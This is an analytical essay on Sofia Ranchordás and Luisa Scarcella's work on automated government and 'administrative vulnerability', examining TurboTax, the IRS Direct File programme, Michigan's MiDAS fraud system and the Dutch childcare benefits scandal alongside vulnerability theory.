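# Sofia Ranchordás on automated government, vulnerable citizens and intermediaries

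## The 2021 article and what it means by an intermediary

*Automated Government for Vulnerable Citizens* (2021) is a law review article about the software people now use to file taxes and claim benefits, and about the people for whom it works badly. Sofia Ranchordás, then Professor of European and Comparative Public Law at the University of Groningen, wrote it with Luisa Scarcella, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Antwerp's DigiTax Centre. According to her Tilburg University profile, Ranchordás is now Full Professor of Administrative Law there and holds a part-time chair at Luiss Guido Carli in Rome.

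Ranchordás and Scarcella claim that governments have put software between themselves and citizens with an "average citizen" in mind, someone who reads well enough and has a computer, a steady internet connection and some time to spare. People who do not fit this description use their rights less, and the state punishes their mistakes more harshly. The evidence comes from three cases in tax and social security: TurboTax, a commercial program for filing American tax returns; MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud; and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud.

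### Digital government and who can use it

Governments began by scanning documents, building websites and putting forms online. This stage is usually called e-government, and it often didn't change how the offices behind the website worked. In the later stage, called digital government, technology becomes an integrated part of how the state works, and officials redesign services around it. Tax returns illustrate the difference. Sending the old form over the internet mainly changes how it is delivered, since the taxpayer still fills it in and the authority still checks it. With a pre-filled return, the authority fills in the form using data it already holds from earlier returns and third parties, then asks the taxpayer to check it.

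Much of this work now runs on automated decision systems, meaning software that assesses a case for an official or decides it in the official's place. In a rule-based system, programmers write the legal conditions as a chain of if-then steps, such as "if the income is below the threshold and the child attends a licensed nursery, then pay." A machine-learning system finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict, for example, which claims are fraudulent. Its decisions can be harder to contest, because a judge can follow if-then steps but nobody may be able to make sense of a machine-learning model's results. If the agency keeps retraining the model on new data, last year's version may also no longer exist to be examined. Ranchordás and Scarcella note that in 2021 most public authorities still used systems that only gave officials rankings or preliminary analyses.

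Self-service is the principle that citizens should be able to deal with the state from home, without an official's help. Ranchordás (2020), in *The Digitization of Government and Digital Exclusion*, discusses it alongside a second policy, "digital by default", under which authorities make the website the normal way to reach them. The British government put the savings at between £1.7 and £1.8 billion a year. Counters and paper forms may remain, but people tend to follow defaults, and Ranchordás warns that governments may then underfund the older channels. She also observes that self-service often sets aside "traditional and patronizing" help, such as the civil servant who fills in a form for someone who cannot read. The 2021 article repeats this remark almost word for word, but describes the help as patronising "albeit necessary".

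Whether people can serve themselves depends on the digital divide, a term that once meant having or lacking an internet connection. Ranchordás and Scarcella use the plural to cover unequal access to fast broadband and computers, unequal skill, and unequal opportunity to do anything useful online. They cite research from Los Angeles County which found that low-income and minority areas were less likely to have fibre connections or competing providers, especially poor areas with a large share of Black residents. People with a good connection may still lack the skills to use online services. Ranchordás (2020), in *Automation of Public Services and Digital Exclusion*, a column for a constitutional law blog, mentions people who have difficulty reading and writing, and who may find it easier to explain themselves to a civil servant than to complete an online form. They cannot switch to another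 tax authority the way they could switch banks.

### From red tape to punishment

The 2021 article starts from a problem that predates computers. Red tape, delays, inconsistent rules and incomprehensible letters discourage people from claiming what the law gives them, as scholars have documented for decades. Ranchordás and Scarcella think digital government has mostly failed to bring the promised relief, because few countries built new procedures to go with the new technology (Estonia is their exception). In some places, for example, citizens must complete a form online, then print, sign and post it.

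Technology has therefore become what the 2021 article calls "an additional layer of bureaucracy", and people need a computer, a stable connection and some skill to get through it. Someone who did not understand the conditions for a benefit on paper will not understand them on a screen, and must now manage an online account as well. During the pandemic, millions of older people had trouble registering for a Covid-19 vaccination.

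The 2021 article sometimes makes the general claim that technology "has not reduced administrative burdens". This goes too far, because the article also grants that a growing number of citizens benefit from online services, and that automation is convenient for people with middling or high incomes who are at ease with computers. The narrower claim that the work became lighter for many people and heavier for some is defensible. The second group is easy to miss, as a figure in Ranchordás's 2020 paper shows. In Sweden, Estonia, Finland and Denmark, 90 per cent of internet users aged 16 to 74 choose the government portal when they request a public service. That figure excludes everyone who never goes online and everyone over 74, and these groups include many of the people the argument is about.

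The last step of the argument connects problems of access to punishment. People who cannot question what the screen shows may accept less than the law allows, and those who misunderstand the rules enter the wrong data. The authority then runs that data through a fraud detection system. Citizens have little control over what other data the system uses and often cannot reconstruct how it reached its result. At that stage, an honest mistake looks much like attempted fraud. Authorities also have a financial reason to pursue such cases, since simple errors by people without advisers cost little to find and seldom end in court. Rita de la Feria, a tax law scholar, calls this selective enforcement.

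This step needs more proof than the others. Even if vulnerable people make more errors, the state may not punish them more. The article's three cases must show that the detectors pick up the kinds of errors these people make, and that nobody corrects the result afterwards.

### What counts as an intermediary

Ranchordás and Scarcella use "intermediary" chiefly for software, though in ordinary speech the word usually means a person who acts as a go-between. The "intermediating rights" in their subtitle likewise refers chiefly to what software does. As they use the term, a technological intermediary is publicly or privately made software that a citizen must use to meet a duty or claim a right. Tax software can serve both purposes at once, because a citizen must file the return by law and can't receive any refund without it.

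The word "intermediary" covers two rather different kinds of software. Filing software is a gateway that citizens use directly. A fraud detector runs out of their sight on data from several sources, and they may first learn of it from a letter demanding money. Ranchordás and Scarcella count the detector as an intermediary because accused people cannot properly use their right to contest its result if they cannot learn how the detector reached it. This stretches the word somewhat, but in both cases the use of a right depends on software that the citizen did not choose and may not understand.

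People and organisations can be intermediaries too, and intermediaries differ in whom they serve and who answers for their errors. A private company's software serves its customers only to the extent that this also serves the company. Ranchordás and Scarcella describe tax programs that steer users towards paid extras and, in complex cases, apply the reading of the law least likely to bring an audit, even if the user pays more tax than necessary. If the return is wrong, the tax authority holds the taxpayer responsible, and most American taxpayers who blamed the program in court have lost. Responsibility is even harder to trace when a government hires a firm to build a fraud detector, because courts and agencies struggle to apply public-law duties to a private contractor.

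Publicly made software removes the profit motive, but it still serves an authority that wants to keep costs down as well as make correct decisions. Public ownership also does not settle who pays for mistakes. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), offers an online tool called the Interactive Tax Assistant, in which users answer simple questions and receive what looks like personal advice. The IRS does not treat this as written advice that taxpayers may rely on, so someone who follows wrong advice from the tool can still owe a penalty. Wealthier taxpayers can consult an adviser or pay the IRS for a formal ruling.

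An official at a counter works for the same authority, under the same pressure to save money, but can listen. Ranchordás (2024) argues in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* that a decision-maker should typically hear out a person in extraordinary circumstances who asks for an exception. The authority is accountable for the official's decisions. Human discretion carries risks such as favouritism and fatigue, and Ranchordás credits automation with reducing some of them. But she worries that the counters are disappearing and that the remaining officials, who lack enough training and time, tend to confirm what the system has prepared.

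Helpers outside government serve the citizen, but it is much less clear who is responsible for them. *Informal Welfare* (IT University of Copenhagen, 2021), an account of digital welfare in Denmark, describes library volunteers who help people with benefit applications from start to finish. They ring the authorities, offer emotional support, look after people's passwords and sometimes teach them ways round an app that does not work. The Danish state makes the digital channel compulsory and then relies on volunteers and relatives to help people use it. Giest and Samuels (2022), in *Administrative burden in digital public service delivery*, used interviews and observation to study support programmes in Dutch libraries, which they treat as part of a "social infrastructure" for citizens who struggle with online services.

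Most help of this kind has no organisation behind it. In *The Missing Link*, Toro-Maureira, Olivares and colleagues (2025) use a national survey in Chile to distinguish five types of intermediary between citizens and online government, including family members, peers and political figures. A daughter who files her father's claim probably wants what he wants, while a local politician who files it may also want a vote. Neither is likely to face any official consequence for a wrong entry, and the authority will normally hold the person named on the form responsible.

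Ranchordás and Scarcella say little about such helpers. They mention in passing that many people cannot afford professional tax preparers, and they remark more than once that online services lack human assistance. They call for such assistance only briefly, at the very end, in one sentence supporting public programmes of digital assistance and in the conclusion's list of reforms, which includes "more digital or human assistance". A theory of human intermediaries has to come from elsewhere, including Ranchordás's other work.

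### Why software differs from a sheet of paper

Ranchordás and Scarcella write that the software between citizen and state, "contrary to a sheet of paper", is not neutral, partly because it simplifies the law. Someone has to decide what a complicated tax rule means to turn it into a plain question on a screen, and the user sees only the question. The American legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the term "simplexity" for officials presenting the law as simple while it remains complex. Software also sorts people into categories that suit average citizens best, and it builds risk profiles from historical data that may carry old discrimination into new decisions. Citizens can rarely opt out, least of all from fraud detection. Ranchordás and Scarcella add that courts increasingly defer to technological evidence.

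The 2021 article understates the problems with paper forms, which also settle which facts count. Sarah Lawsky, a tax scholar whose work it discusses, argues that tax software encodes the government's forms and not the law. If so, much of the interpretation happened before programmers were involved. Ranchordás's 2024 chapter partly concedes this by including hard-copy checklists and risk matrices among the older technologies that largely determined how officials made decisions. Her complaint about digital systems is now more specific. Once a transaction moves into software, the interface is hard to change, and the state can shift from establishing what a person did to predicting what people in the same group will do. That seems the stronger version of the claim, since a paper form may be unfair but cannot match its contents against other databases or nudge the reader towards an upgrade.

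Ranchordás and Scarcella conclude that automation "in itself is neither good nor bad", so "not neutral" does not mean harmful. They also conclude that automation combined with human judgment could restrain officials who misuse their discretion. They object to how governments have designed and bought it.

Ranchordás and Scarcella present this attention to design as new. Earlier legal scholarship had concentrated on biased data and opaque algorithms, which better data or published code might fix. But a system with neither fault can still shut people out. A claimant without an internet connection cannot use a benefits website, even if its data is clean and its rules are fully public, and a fraud detector that meets the same standards may still flag a confused answer as false. Ranchordás and Scarcella therefore examine the whole process a citizen goes through, from the wording of the form and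 the device needed to open it to the authority's choice of whom to pursue.

The 2021 article is new partly because it combines earlier work on digital exclusion with enforcement. Media scholars had studied the digital divide for years, as Ranchordás acknowledged in her 2020 column, and her paper of the same year had already argued that digital exclusion may amount to unequal treatment in law. The 2021 article added that citizens who struggle with the website are later checked by the fraud detector, with records full of mistakes.

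## Three cases of software between citizens and the state

### TurboTax

TurboTax is the mildest of the three cases, since its users may lose money but nobody accuses them of fraud. Intuit's program fills in a tax return from users' answers to questions about their income and family. About 40 million Americans were using it when Ranchordás and Scarcella wrote their article.

Intuit had lobbied hard against government-run free filing. In a 2003 agreement, the IRS promised not to "compete with" an alliance of tax software companies by offering free online returns. In exchange, the companies had to give a basic version to people on low incomes (by 2021, those with an adjusted gross income below $72,000). The arrangement, known as Free File, covered only the federal return, so the companies could charge for the state return and sell extras. In 2006 the Taxpayer Advocate, an ombudsman inside the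 IRS, listed a $35 "audit defense" among Intuit's upgrades. It paid for representation in an audit but not for any additional tax the audit found was owed.

Ranchordás and Scarcella mention in a footnote that the IRS let taxpayers above the income limit fill in and submit an electronic form for free, so their statement that these taxpayers had to pay to file online isn't quite right. But the form was probably little use to someone who needed the software's plain questions.

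Intuit left Free File in 2021 but kept its own TurboTax Free Edition. Ranchordás and Scarcella say this product relies on "dark patterns", meaning colours, wording and layout that steer people into purchases they don't need. Anyone can start a return in it, but people who enter disqualifying information get a prompt to upgrade before they can file, as the federal appeals court explained in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Unemployment income used to be disqualifying, so someone who had lost a job that year could discover halfway through that they didn't qualify for the free product. Many people at that point would rather pay than start again and risk trouble with the IRS. Ranchordás and Scarcella call this fear "government anxiety" and think the company's strategy depends on it.

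On simple questions, tax programs tend to repeat the government's guidance. On hard ones, they give cautious answers, which can make users overpay. The companies that sell the programs have a commercial motive for this caution, because audited customers are bad publicity. A customer who pays too much will probably never notice, and the government has little reason to object. Ranchordás and Scarcella give no figure for these overpayments. Some users might also choose the cautious answer if asked, since people without an adviser have the most to fear from an audit.

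The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, challenged Intuit's use of the word "free" in advertisements in 2022. It failed to get a preliminary injunction in federal court and took the case to its in-house judge, who found that the advertisements were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers. The commissioners agreed, and in January 2024 they barred Intuit for twenty years from advertising anything as free unless it met strict conditions. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the order because it held that only a court may decide such claims. It did not rule on whether the advertisements deceived anyone. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in June that it would not take the case to the Supreme Court, though the FTC can still sue in an ordinary federal court.

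### Direct File and the case for public software

Ranchordás and Scarcella propose that governments "do it themselves". The American government already holds most people's wage and interest data and uses it to check their returns. It could therefore send out pre-filled returns, as the Dutch authorities do, and nobody would have a reason to sell taxpayers an upgrade. They concede that this would not improve people's digital skills or their understanding of tax law.

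The United States then tried something similar. In 2022 Congress paid the IRS to design a free filing system of its own, Direct File, which opened to taxpayers in 12 states in 2024 and 25 states in 2025. The fullest account is *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The IRS estimated that more than 32 million people could have used Direct File in 2025. About 751,000 registered, but 59 per cent of them never submitted a return through it. Nearly 300,000 people, or about one in a hundred of those eligible, did use it to file, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts focus to Free File upgrades*.

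Officials blamed limited publicity and news stories in February 2025 that wrongly reported the end of the programme. Some people also learned only after registering that their state or type of income made them ineligible. The IRS did not survey those who gave up, so nobody knows how many were the vulnerable citizens Ranchordás and Scarcella write about.

People who finished a return rated Direct File highly, Route Fifty reported in *Direct File won't happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025). The service imported most of the wage form automatically, though users still had to fill in several boxes themselves. The IRS rejected 27 per cent of returns in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. But TIGTA auditors identified 2,037 taxpayers whose returns were rejected because of errors that Direct File could have pointed out before they submitted them.

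In October 2025 the Treasury suspended Direct File, citing low use and high cost, and recommended strengthening Free File instead. Estimates of the cost differ. Nextgov/FCW reported $41 million for the last season in *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025), while TIGTA counted $16.2 million up to the end of May. Both figures leave out help from other parts of the IRS. Low use is an odd reason to prefer Free File. The Treasury estimated that only 2.8 per cent of eligible filers used it for tax year 2024, more than twenty years after it began. TIGTA had earlier found that many eligible people had never heard of Free File and that some of the companies hid their Free File pages from search engines.

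Direct File showed that the IRS could build the software, but two seasons were too few to show whether it would have reached people who struggle with forms. The remedy also depends on a government that wants to keep the software running.

### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which it had hired outside firms to build. Ranchordás and Scarcella put the price at $47 million. Robert Charette gives $44,400,558 in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article for an engineering magazine. The agency wanted to pay only eligible people, handle claims faster and cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The number of fraud suspects soon rose fivefold.

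One cause was a formula called income spreading. MiDAS averaged a person's quarterly earnings over every week of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, $6,500 in all, and then loses her job. She claims benefit and truthfully reports no income for week ten. MiDAS divides $6,500 by 13 and credits her with $500 in every week, including week ten, so her report looks like fraud. If she drew $300 a week for the eight weeks after losing her job, the agency could demand the $2,400 back. Michigan's penalty of 400 per cent would add $9,600 and bring the bill to $12,000.

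Ranchordás and Scarcella describe the victims in all their cases as people punished for failing to navigate legal and digital systems, but the woman in this example made no mistake, and better digital skills would not have protected her. Income spreading could catch anyone who was out of work for part of a quarter.

Their account fits the next stage better. The agency sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain what they had supposedly done. Some answers could lead to a fraud accusation against a claimant who had made a filing mistake. One was "I needed the money", according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*. The agency sent notices to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. It left more than 90 per cent of calls to its help line unanswered.

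A person had 30 days to appeal before the debt went automatically to collection. Michigan Public (2015) reported that some people first heard of the accusation when the state took part of their wages or their tax refund. Evictions and bankruptcies followed. Charette reports that the agency's takings rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

Ranchordás and Scarcella give three error rates for MiDAS, which come from two different reviews by the state.

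| Review | How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full, 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full, 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 per cent comes from the partial review, in which the state upheld only 1,462 findings, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. The 2021 article gives this figure alongside the 44 per cent in its main text and gives the 85 per cent only in a footnote. The fair comparison is between 85 and 44 per cent, since both come from the full review. An investigator who is wrong 44 per cent of the time is a poor safeguard, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much human checking helps, because the cases that went to an investigator may have differed from the start.

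The figure of 34,000 false accusations is 85 per cent of the 40,195 computer-only cases. It counts cases, not people, and leaves out nearly 10,000 reversed findings that had involved an investigator. According to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), the state reversed about 44,000 findings in all and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money, because the State of Michigan first checked whether the agency had paid someone too much, and then whether that person had tried to cheat.

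The agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in August 2015. Refunds of $20.8 million followed, but compensation for lost homes and ruined credit took much longer. In *Bauserman*, a class action in the state courts, judges at first dismissed the claims because the victims had missed a filing deadline, although some said they never received the notices. The case ended in January 2024, when a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In *Cahoo*, a federal case, the claimants also sued the contractors. A judge ruled in December 2020 that their injuries were "fairly traceable" to two of the firms, Fast Enterprises and CSG. The ruling allowed the claims against both firms to proceed but did not establish that they were liable.

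### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a monthly contribution towards licensed childcare, which covers up to 90 per cent of the cost for low-income families. The tax authority's website calculates a provisional amount, but parents are responsible for meeting every condition and must repay the money if they turn out not to qualify.

Much of the harm came from how much the authority reclaimed. It could treat a missing signature, or a single missing payment of €200, as fraud and demand the whole year's benefit back. In a hypothetical case, parents who received €9,000 and fell €200 short would owe all €9,000, which is 45 times the sum in dispute, plus interest. A rule that lets a small shortfall cancel the entire entitlement is enough to produce this result without machine learning, provided that officials apply it and judges don't stop them. The country's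 highest administrative court later admitted that it had trusted the authorities too much.

Software played a larger part in choosing which families the authority inspected. A self-learning algorithm scored applications on about a dozen indicators and flagged high-risk applications for an official to examine. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority had processed applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The authority admitted selecting at least 11,000 parents for extensive inspection because of their ethnic origin or dual nationality.

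The officials who examined the flagged files rarely overruled the algorithm. Ranchordás and Scarcella say that these officials worked hastily, and quote internal messages in which officials called parents a "nest of Antilleans". Human review is supposed to catch an algorithm's errors, but officials who already expected fraud from such families had little reason to doubt a high score and probably made the same errors.

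Ranchordás had earlier been more reluctant to blame the software. In *Bureaucracy and Vulnerability in the (Digital) Administrative State*, a September 2020 column, she wrote that the affair "cannot be blamed on technology as such" and pointed to human bias, incompetence and pressure to meet performance targets. The 2021 article gives the algorithm a larger role. Her first judgment still looks right about the repayment rule and about the 300 or so families who lost their benefits in 2014, before the period in which the regulator established discrimination. It is less convincing about selection, where the algorithm applied the same prejudice to every application it scored.

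The government resigned in January 2021, when the number of affected families was about 26,000. It had promised victims €30,000 each, but most had received nothing by the middle of that year. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

### Cheap cases

Ranchordás and Scarcella connect the three cases through selective enforcement, the preference for pursuing cases that are cheap to detect. De la Feria traces this preference to the financial crisis of 2008–2009, after which governments cared more about the revenue they lost to fraud than about fraud itself. Performance targets make these cases even more attractive.

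Their main figures come from American tax audits. The IRS audited 1.4 per cent of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, and 1.6 per cent of the highest earners. Claimants were about twice as likely to be audited as people earning between $200,000 and $500,000. The IRS explained that it can automate audits of the credit and needs few staff for them, which is more or less de la Feria's point. The IRS has a reason to audit these claims, since about 24 per cent of payments under the credit in 2020 were improper. Ranchordás and Scarcella reply that years of audits have hardly reduced the errors, because the rules are so complicated.

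These figures cover IRS checks, not punishments, so they support only part of the claim that the state treats vulnerable people more harshly. The idea also fits some of the three cases better than others. TurboTax does not enforce anything. De la Feria's theory is about which frauds an authority chooses to pursue, while most of the people MiDAS accused had committed no fraud. Michigan still had the incentive the theory describes, because accusations cost it almost nothing to make and brought in large penalties, and a person who never saw the notice could not contest it.

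### Public and private software

American law has a category of "inherently governmental" work, so bound up with the public interest that government employees must do it. Ranchordás and Scarcella think detecting and punishing fraud belongs in this category. They cite a 2014 Dutch court ruling, in a case about private detectives, that a public body could not outsource welfare fraud investigations without a specific law allowing it. They also call tax filing software an "indispensable service" that the state itself should offer.

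The argument is strongest for TurboTax, where the upselling follows directly from the need to make a profit. It is weaker for fraud detection. Contractors built MiDAS, but the agency decided what it was for, collected the penalties and defended it against internal warnings. The Dutch system was entirely public and did comparable damage. Ranchordás and Scarcella acknowledge that public systems can go wrong in the same way.

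The two kinds of software are also alike in their secrecy. Michigan and its contractors refused to disclose their algorithms, according to Bridge Michigan. The Dutch government did the same with SyRI, another of its fraud detection systems, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew the risk indicators. A court in The Hague ruled against SyRI in 2020 because it interfered too much with privacy.

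Outsourcing makes it harder to establish who must pay, as the *Cahoo* claimants discovered. A ban on outsourcing would have kept the contractors out of Michigan's fraud decisions, but the agency's own programmers could have written the same averaging formula. In the Netherlands, a ban would have changed very little because civil servants were already making the decisions.

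## Administrative vulnerability and the average citizen

### Who the average citizen is

Governments design their software for an "average citizen", which Ranchordás notes in her 2024 chapter is not a legal term. In practice, it covers everyone without a disability that entitles them to assistance. Officials who assume that all these people can cope will tend to see a series of mistakes as a sign of fraud.

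The word "average" is misleading, as figures in the 2021 article show. About 130 million Americans read below the level of a sixth-grader (aged eleven or twelve), and around 60 per cent of adults lack sufficient digital skills, such as the ability to spot a phishing message. The typical American may therefore not be an average citizen, although Ranchordás and Scarcella also call average citizens "the most representative category statistically speaking". They suspect that the technology industry pictures the average citizen as a man who is good with computers, whereas a 2018 newspaper profile based on census data and polls described a white woman in her fifties.

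For her inaugural lecture in Tilburg, Ranchordás described the "average citizen" as a middle-aged man with a steady job and a stable family, a figure she traces to stereotypes from the 1950s, according to Tilburg University's *Digital government is blind to millions of 'non-average' citizens* (2024). "Ideal citizen", which the university also uses, is a better name for him. A service that offers only an online form, in official language and with a deadline, requires roughly his abilities, though nobody has shown that designers have him in mind.

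### The definition and the gap it should fill

In *Administrative Vulnerability and Digital Technology*, a November 2020 column for the constitutional law blog, Ranchordás (2020) introduced the term "administrative vulnerability" for the condition of people who cannot meet these demands. She defined it as the "full or partial inability to exercise rights before public authorities" and to take part in public life "on equal terms". The 2021 article repeats this definition almost word for word, together with the column's account of the causes. She calls the concept novel in the column, but the 2021 article cites a 2020 Spanish book chapter by Alba Nogueira López and Natalia Paleo Mosquera with "vulnerabilidad administrativa" in its title. The chapter is about the administrative obstacles people meet when they apply to housing programmes.

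The definition describes a result, regardless of its cause. The word "partial" extends it to someone who manages to claim a benefit but cannot work out how to appeal when the amount is wrong.

Ranchordás divides the causes of administrative vulnerability into external ones, such as a low income, and internal ones, such as stress, illiteracy or lack of time. The distinction is blurred because external causes can produce internal ones. A mother with two jobs, for example, lacks time because she lacks money. The column also lists staff cuts and automation as causes. Governments can do more about these than about grief or illiteracy, and Ranchordás gives them more weight in her later work.

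Administrative vulnerability is meant to fill a gap in the law. Statutes such as the Americans with Disabilities Act recognise people with a disability, and authorities treat everyone else as able to manage. Ranchordás and Scarcella write that if people have no documented disability, "their challenges are invisible". They want a "third category" for the millions in between, who make mistakes because they lack time, literacy or mental capacity, or because they are unwilling to use technology. Unwillingness does not fit the definition very well, because someone who could use the website but refuses to can still exercise a right, unless the authority has closed every other channel.

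### The definition applied to three people

Ranchordás's column lists bereavement, unemployment and divorce as events that can leave anyone with too little time or mental capacity for online forms. For example, a lawyer whose husband died last month must claim a survivor's pension online and sort out his taxes, but she cannot concentrate, and he always handled the digital accounts. She counts as vulnerable until she can cope again, which might take three weeks or two years. The authority has registered the death but doesn't know how she is coping. Many widows manage the forms without trouble, and others have a sister who fills them in. Ranchordás says the problem is worse for people without such a network, so whether the lawyer is administratively vulnerable may depend on whether she has someone to help her.

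A man who reads poorly but owns a smartphone is harder to identify. Official statistics show him as connected, so programmes that extend internet access may not reach him, and Ranchordás notes that people like him may be ashamed to admit that they lack digital skills. He may remain vulnerable for the rest of his life unless he learns to read better or the authority lets him speak to someone. Often the authority's first sign of his difficulty will be a wrong entry on a form, which fraud detection systems are also designed to find.

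The municipality of Tilburg had this difficulty on a larger scale, because it did not know which residents most needed digital support. Researchers surveyed residents and found that older people, disabled people, women, and people with little education, low incomes or low literacy lagged behind, according to the University of Twente's *Digitally inclusive municipality of Tilburg*. Because the list includes women, it covers more than half the city's residents. The municipality may find it useful for deciding where to put a help desk, but an official cannot use it to tell which of two applicants is struggling.

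The authority can more easily identify a blind man who is already entitled to help, because he has the papers to prove it. Whether he is administratively vulnerable depends on how well that help works. If the website works with his text-to-speech software, he may be able to use his rights as fully as anyone else, in which case he is disabled but not administratively vulnerable. If it doesn't, he is shut out despite his entitlement.

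In *Empowering Vulnerability* (2024), Malou Beck, a doctoral researcher in Ranchordás's Tilburg team, gives reasons to expect the worse outcome fairly often. Beck cites Swedish research in which blind people and people with several disabilities were among the most disadvantaged online. Assistive technology works best for a single impairment, and many people have more than one. Disabled people also tend to depend more on public services (about 29 per cent of those in the European Union were at risk of poverty in 2020), so they lose more when a benefits website does not work for them. Beck adds that the definition of disability in the United Nations convention can cover temporary impairments and people without official documents. On that reading, the gap in the law is somewhat narrower than Ranchordás and Scarcella suggest.

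The blind man's case also shows that it is wrong to describe administrative vulnerability as a "third category" between average and disabled citizens, because people in both groups can become administratively vulnerable and later stop being so.

### Fineman's universal vulnerability

The idea that anyone can be vulnerable comes from Martha Fineman, an American legal theorist. Her 2008 article on the "vulnerable subject" began a theory that, according to Gordon-Bouvier's *The Vulnerable Subject* (2020), has had "enormous influence" among law and social justice scholars. Fineman argues that everyone is always vulnerable because people have bodies that fall ill and grow old, and because they depend on one another. No amount of money or skill removes this exposure to change. She thinks modern states focus too much on individual liberty and autonomy and neglect people's dependence on one another.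 She wants a "responsive state" that takes it into account.

Unlike anti-discrimination law, the theory starts with the nature and functions of institutions, which apply to everyone, rather than with exclusion and inequality, as Fineman explains in *Vulnerability and Social Justice* (2019). A discrimination lawyer would ask whether a benefits website disadvantages a protected group, while Fineman would ask whether the benefits system suits people who can expect to be ill, bereaved or old at some time in their lives.

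Ranchordás and Scarcella adapt this theory. They credit Fineman with the view that we can all be vulnerable "at some point in life", which is weaker than Fineman's claim that we always are. They add that for many people vulnerability is permanent because of their income, education or ethnicity. They need this addition to explain the Dutch scandal, since a theory about human frailty in general would not account for an authority selecting parents by ethnic origin. But Fineman deliberately avoids defining vulnerability by characteristics such as race and gender, and the addition reintroduces characteristics of this kind.

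In *Vulnerability*, a 2025 handbook entry, Ranchordás and Beck try to combine the two ideas using the bioethicist Florencia Luna's account of vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose. Being a single mother of four may be one layer, and a low income and poor health add more. One layer can also cause another, as when illness leads to debt. The bereaved lawyer has one layer, which will probably go, while the man who reads poorly may have several that stay. Luna's account suits administrative law better than Fineman's because it allows for differences of degree, but it provides no way to weigh one layer against another.

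### Kohn's objection

In *Vulnerability Theory and the Role of Government*, Nina Kohn (2015), an American scholar of elder law, examined Fineman's theory through policy on old age. She concluded that it has limited practical value and tends to promote unduly paternalistic policies. She also argued that it does not show how to divide resources among vulnerable people. If everyone is vulnerable, an official cannot use vulnerability to decide whom to help first. Ranchordás and Scarcella cite Kohn's article in a footnote, next to a remark about people who struggle without being entitled to assistance, but they do not answer her criticism.

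The objection applies less to administrative vulnerability, because being unable to use a right is a much narrower condition than being human. But the problem of allocation remains. Suppose the lawyer, the man with the smartphone and the blind man, whose software has failed, arrive at an office with only one adviser available. All three meet the definition, but it provides no basis for deciding whom to help first.

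Fineman's reply to the charge of vagueness, in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*, is that the call for a responsive state leaves the form of the response open so that countries with different legal systems can find their own solutions. That is reasonable for a general theory, but it doesn't help the adviser.

Boni-Saenz (2020), in *Age, Equality, and Vulnerability*, more usefully suggests giving up equality as the goal and asking whether each person has enough throughout life, where "enough" means the capability to be resilient. In a benefits office, the test might be whether people can complete a claim and correct a mistake before the deadline, and the adviser could first help whoever is least able to do this. Ranchordás would have to change her definition to adopt this test, because "on equal terms" compares citizens with one another. A banker with an accountant will always deal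 with the tax authority on better terms than a man with only a phone, however good the help desk is.

Judges work without a fixed definition of vulnerability. In *Het EVRM en de bescherming van kwetsbare personen in het bestuursrecht*, Barkhuysen and van Emmerik (2024) say that a single definition is hard to give, and they work from cases at the European Court of Human Rights instead. In *Lăcătuş v. Switzerland* (2021), an unemployed and very poor woman who could not read had broken a general ban on begging. The court found a violation of her right to private life, partly because the ban left no room to weigh her circumstances. In *Sentges v. Netherlands* (2003), a man with a severe muscle disease wanted the state to pay for a robotic arm. He lost because states have wide discretion in dividing scarce money for health care. These two cases suggest that judges will use vulnerability to soften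 a rigid rule but hesitate to use it to distribute resources, which is where Kohn found the theory weakest. Case-by-case judgment also comes only after the person has suffered the harm and found a way to court.

### Paternalism and stigma

Kohn's concern about paternalism follows an earlier article in which she argued that American laws meant to protect older adults burden their rights to privacy, consensual sexual relations and equal protection of the law. A benefits agency could make a similar mistake if it marked the lawyer as vulnerable and then insisted that a relative countersign her forms. Ranchordás's definition does not require this. An agency can offer help and let people turn it down, which leaves the lawyer to judge when she needs it. However, a purely voluntary offer may miss the man who is too ashamed to ask.

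The label "vulnerable" can also do harm, since many people associate it with weakness or incompetence. Fineman replies in *'Elderly' as Vulnerable* that vulnerability is not the same as harm, and that it also leads people to love one another, form relationships and build institutions, though this probably does little to reassure someone whom a benefits office has listed as vulnerable.

Beck's reply is more practical. It adapts the "social model" of disability, under which a building with stairs and no ramp disables a wheelchair user. Beck proposes treating structural disadvantage and unequal power as the main causes of vulnerability, so an official would record a fault in the form rather than a defect in the claimant. She accepts that a purely universal approach could leave some groups badly protected, so she keeps specific protection for disabled people while moving the blame to institutions.

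Labelling citizens is riskier in digital government than it was with paper records. Ranchordás and Beck warn that biased algorithms may single out welfare recipients with several layers of vulnerability, whose honest mistakes may then seem to confirm the suspicion. An authority that stored a "vulnerable" marker to help people could add to this danger if the marker were later used in a risk model.

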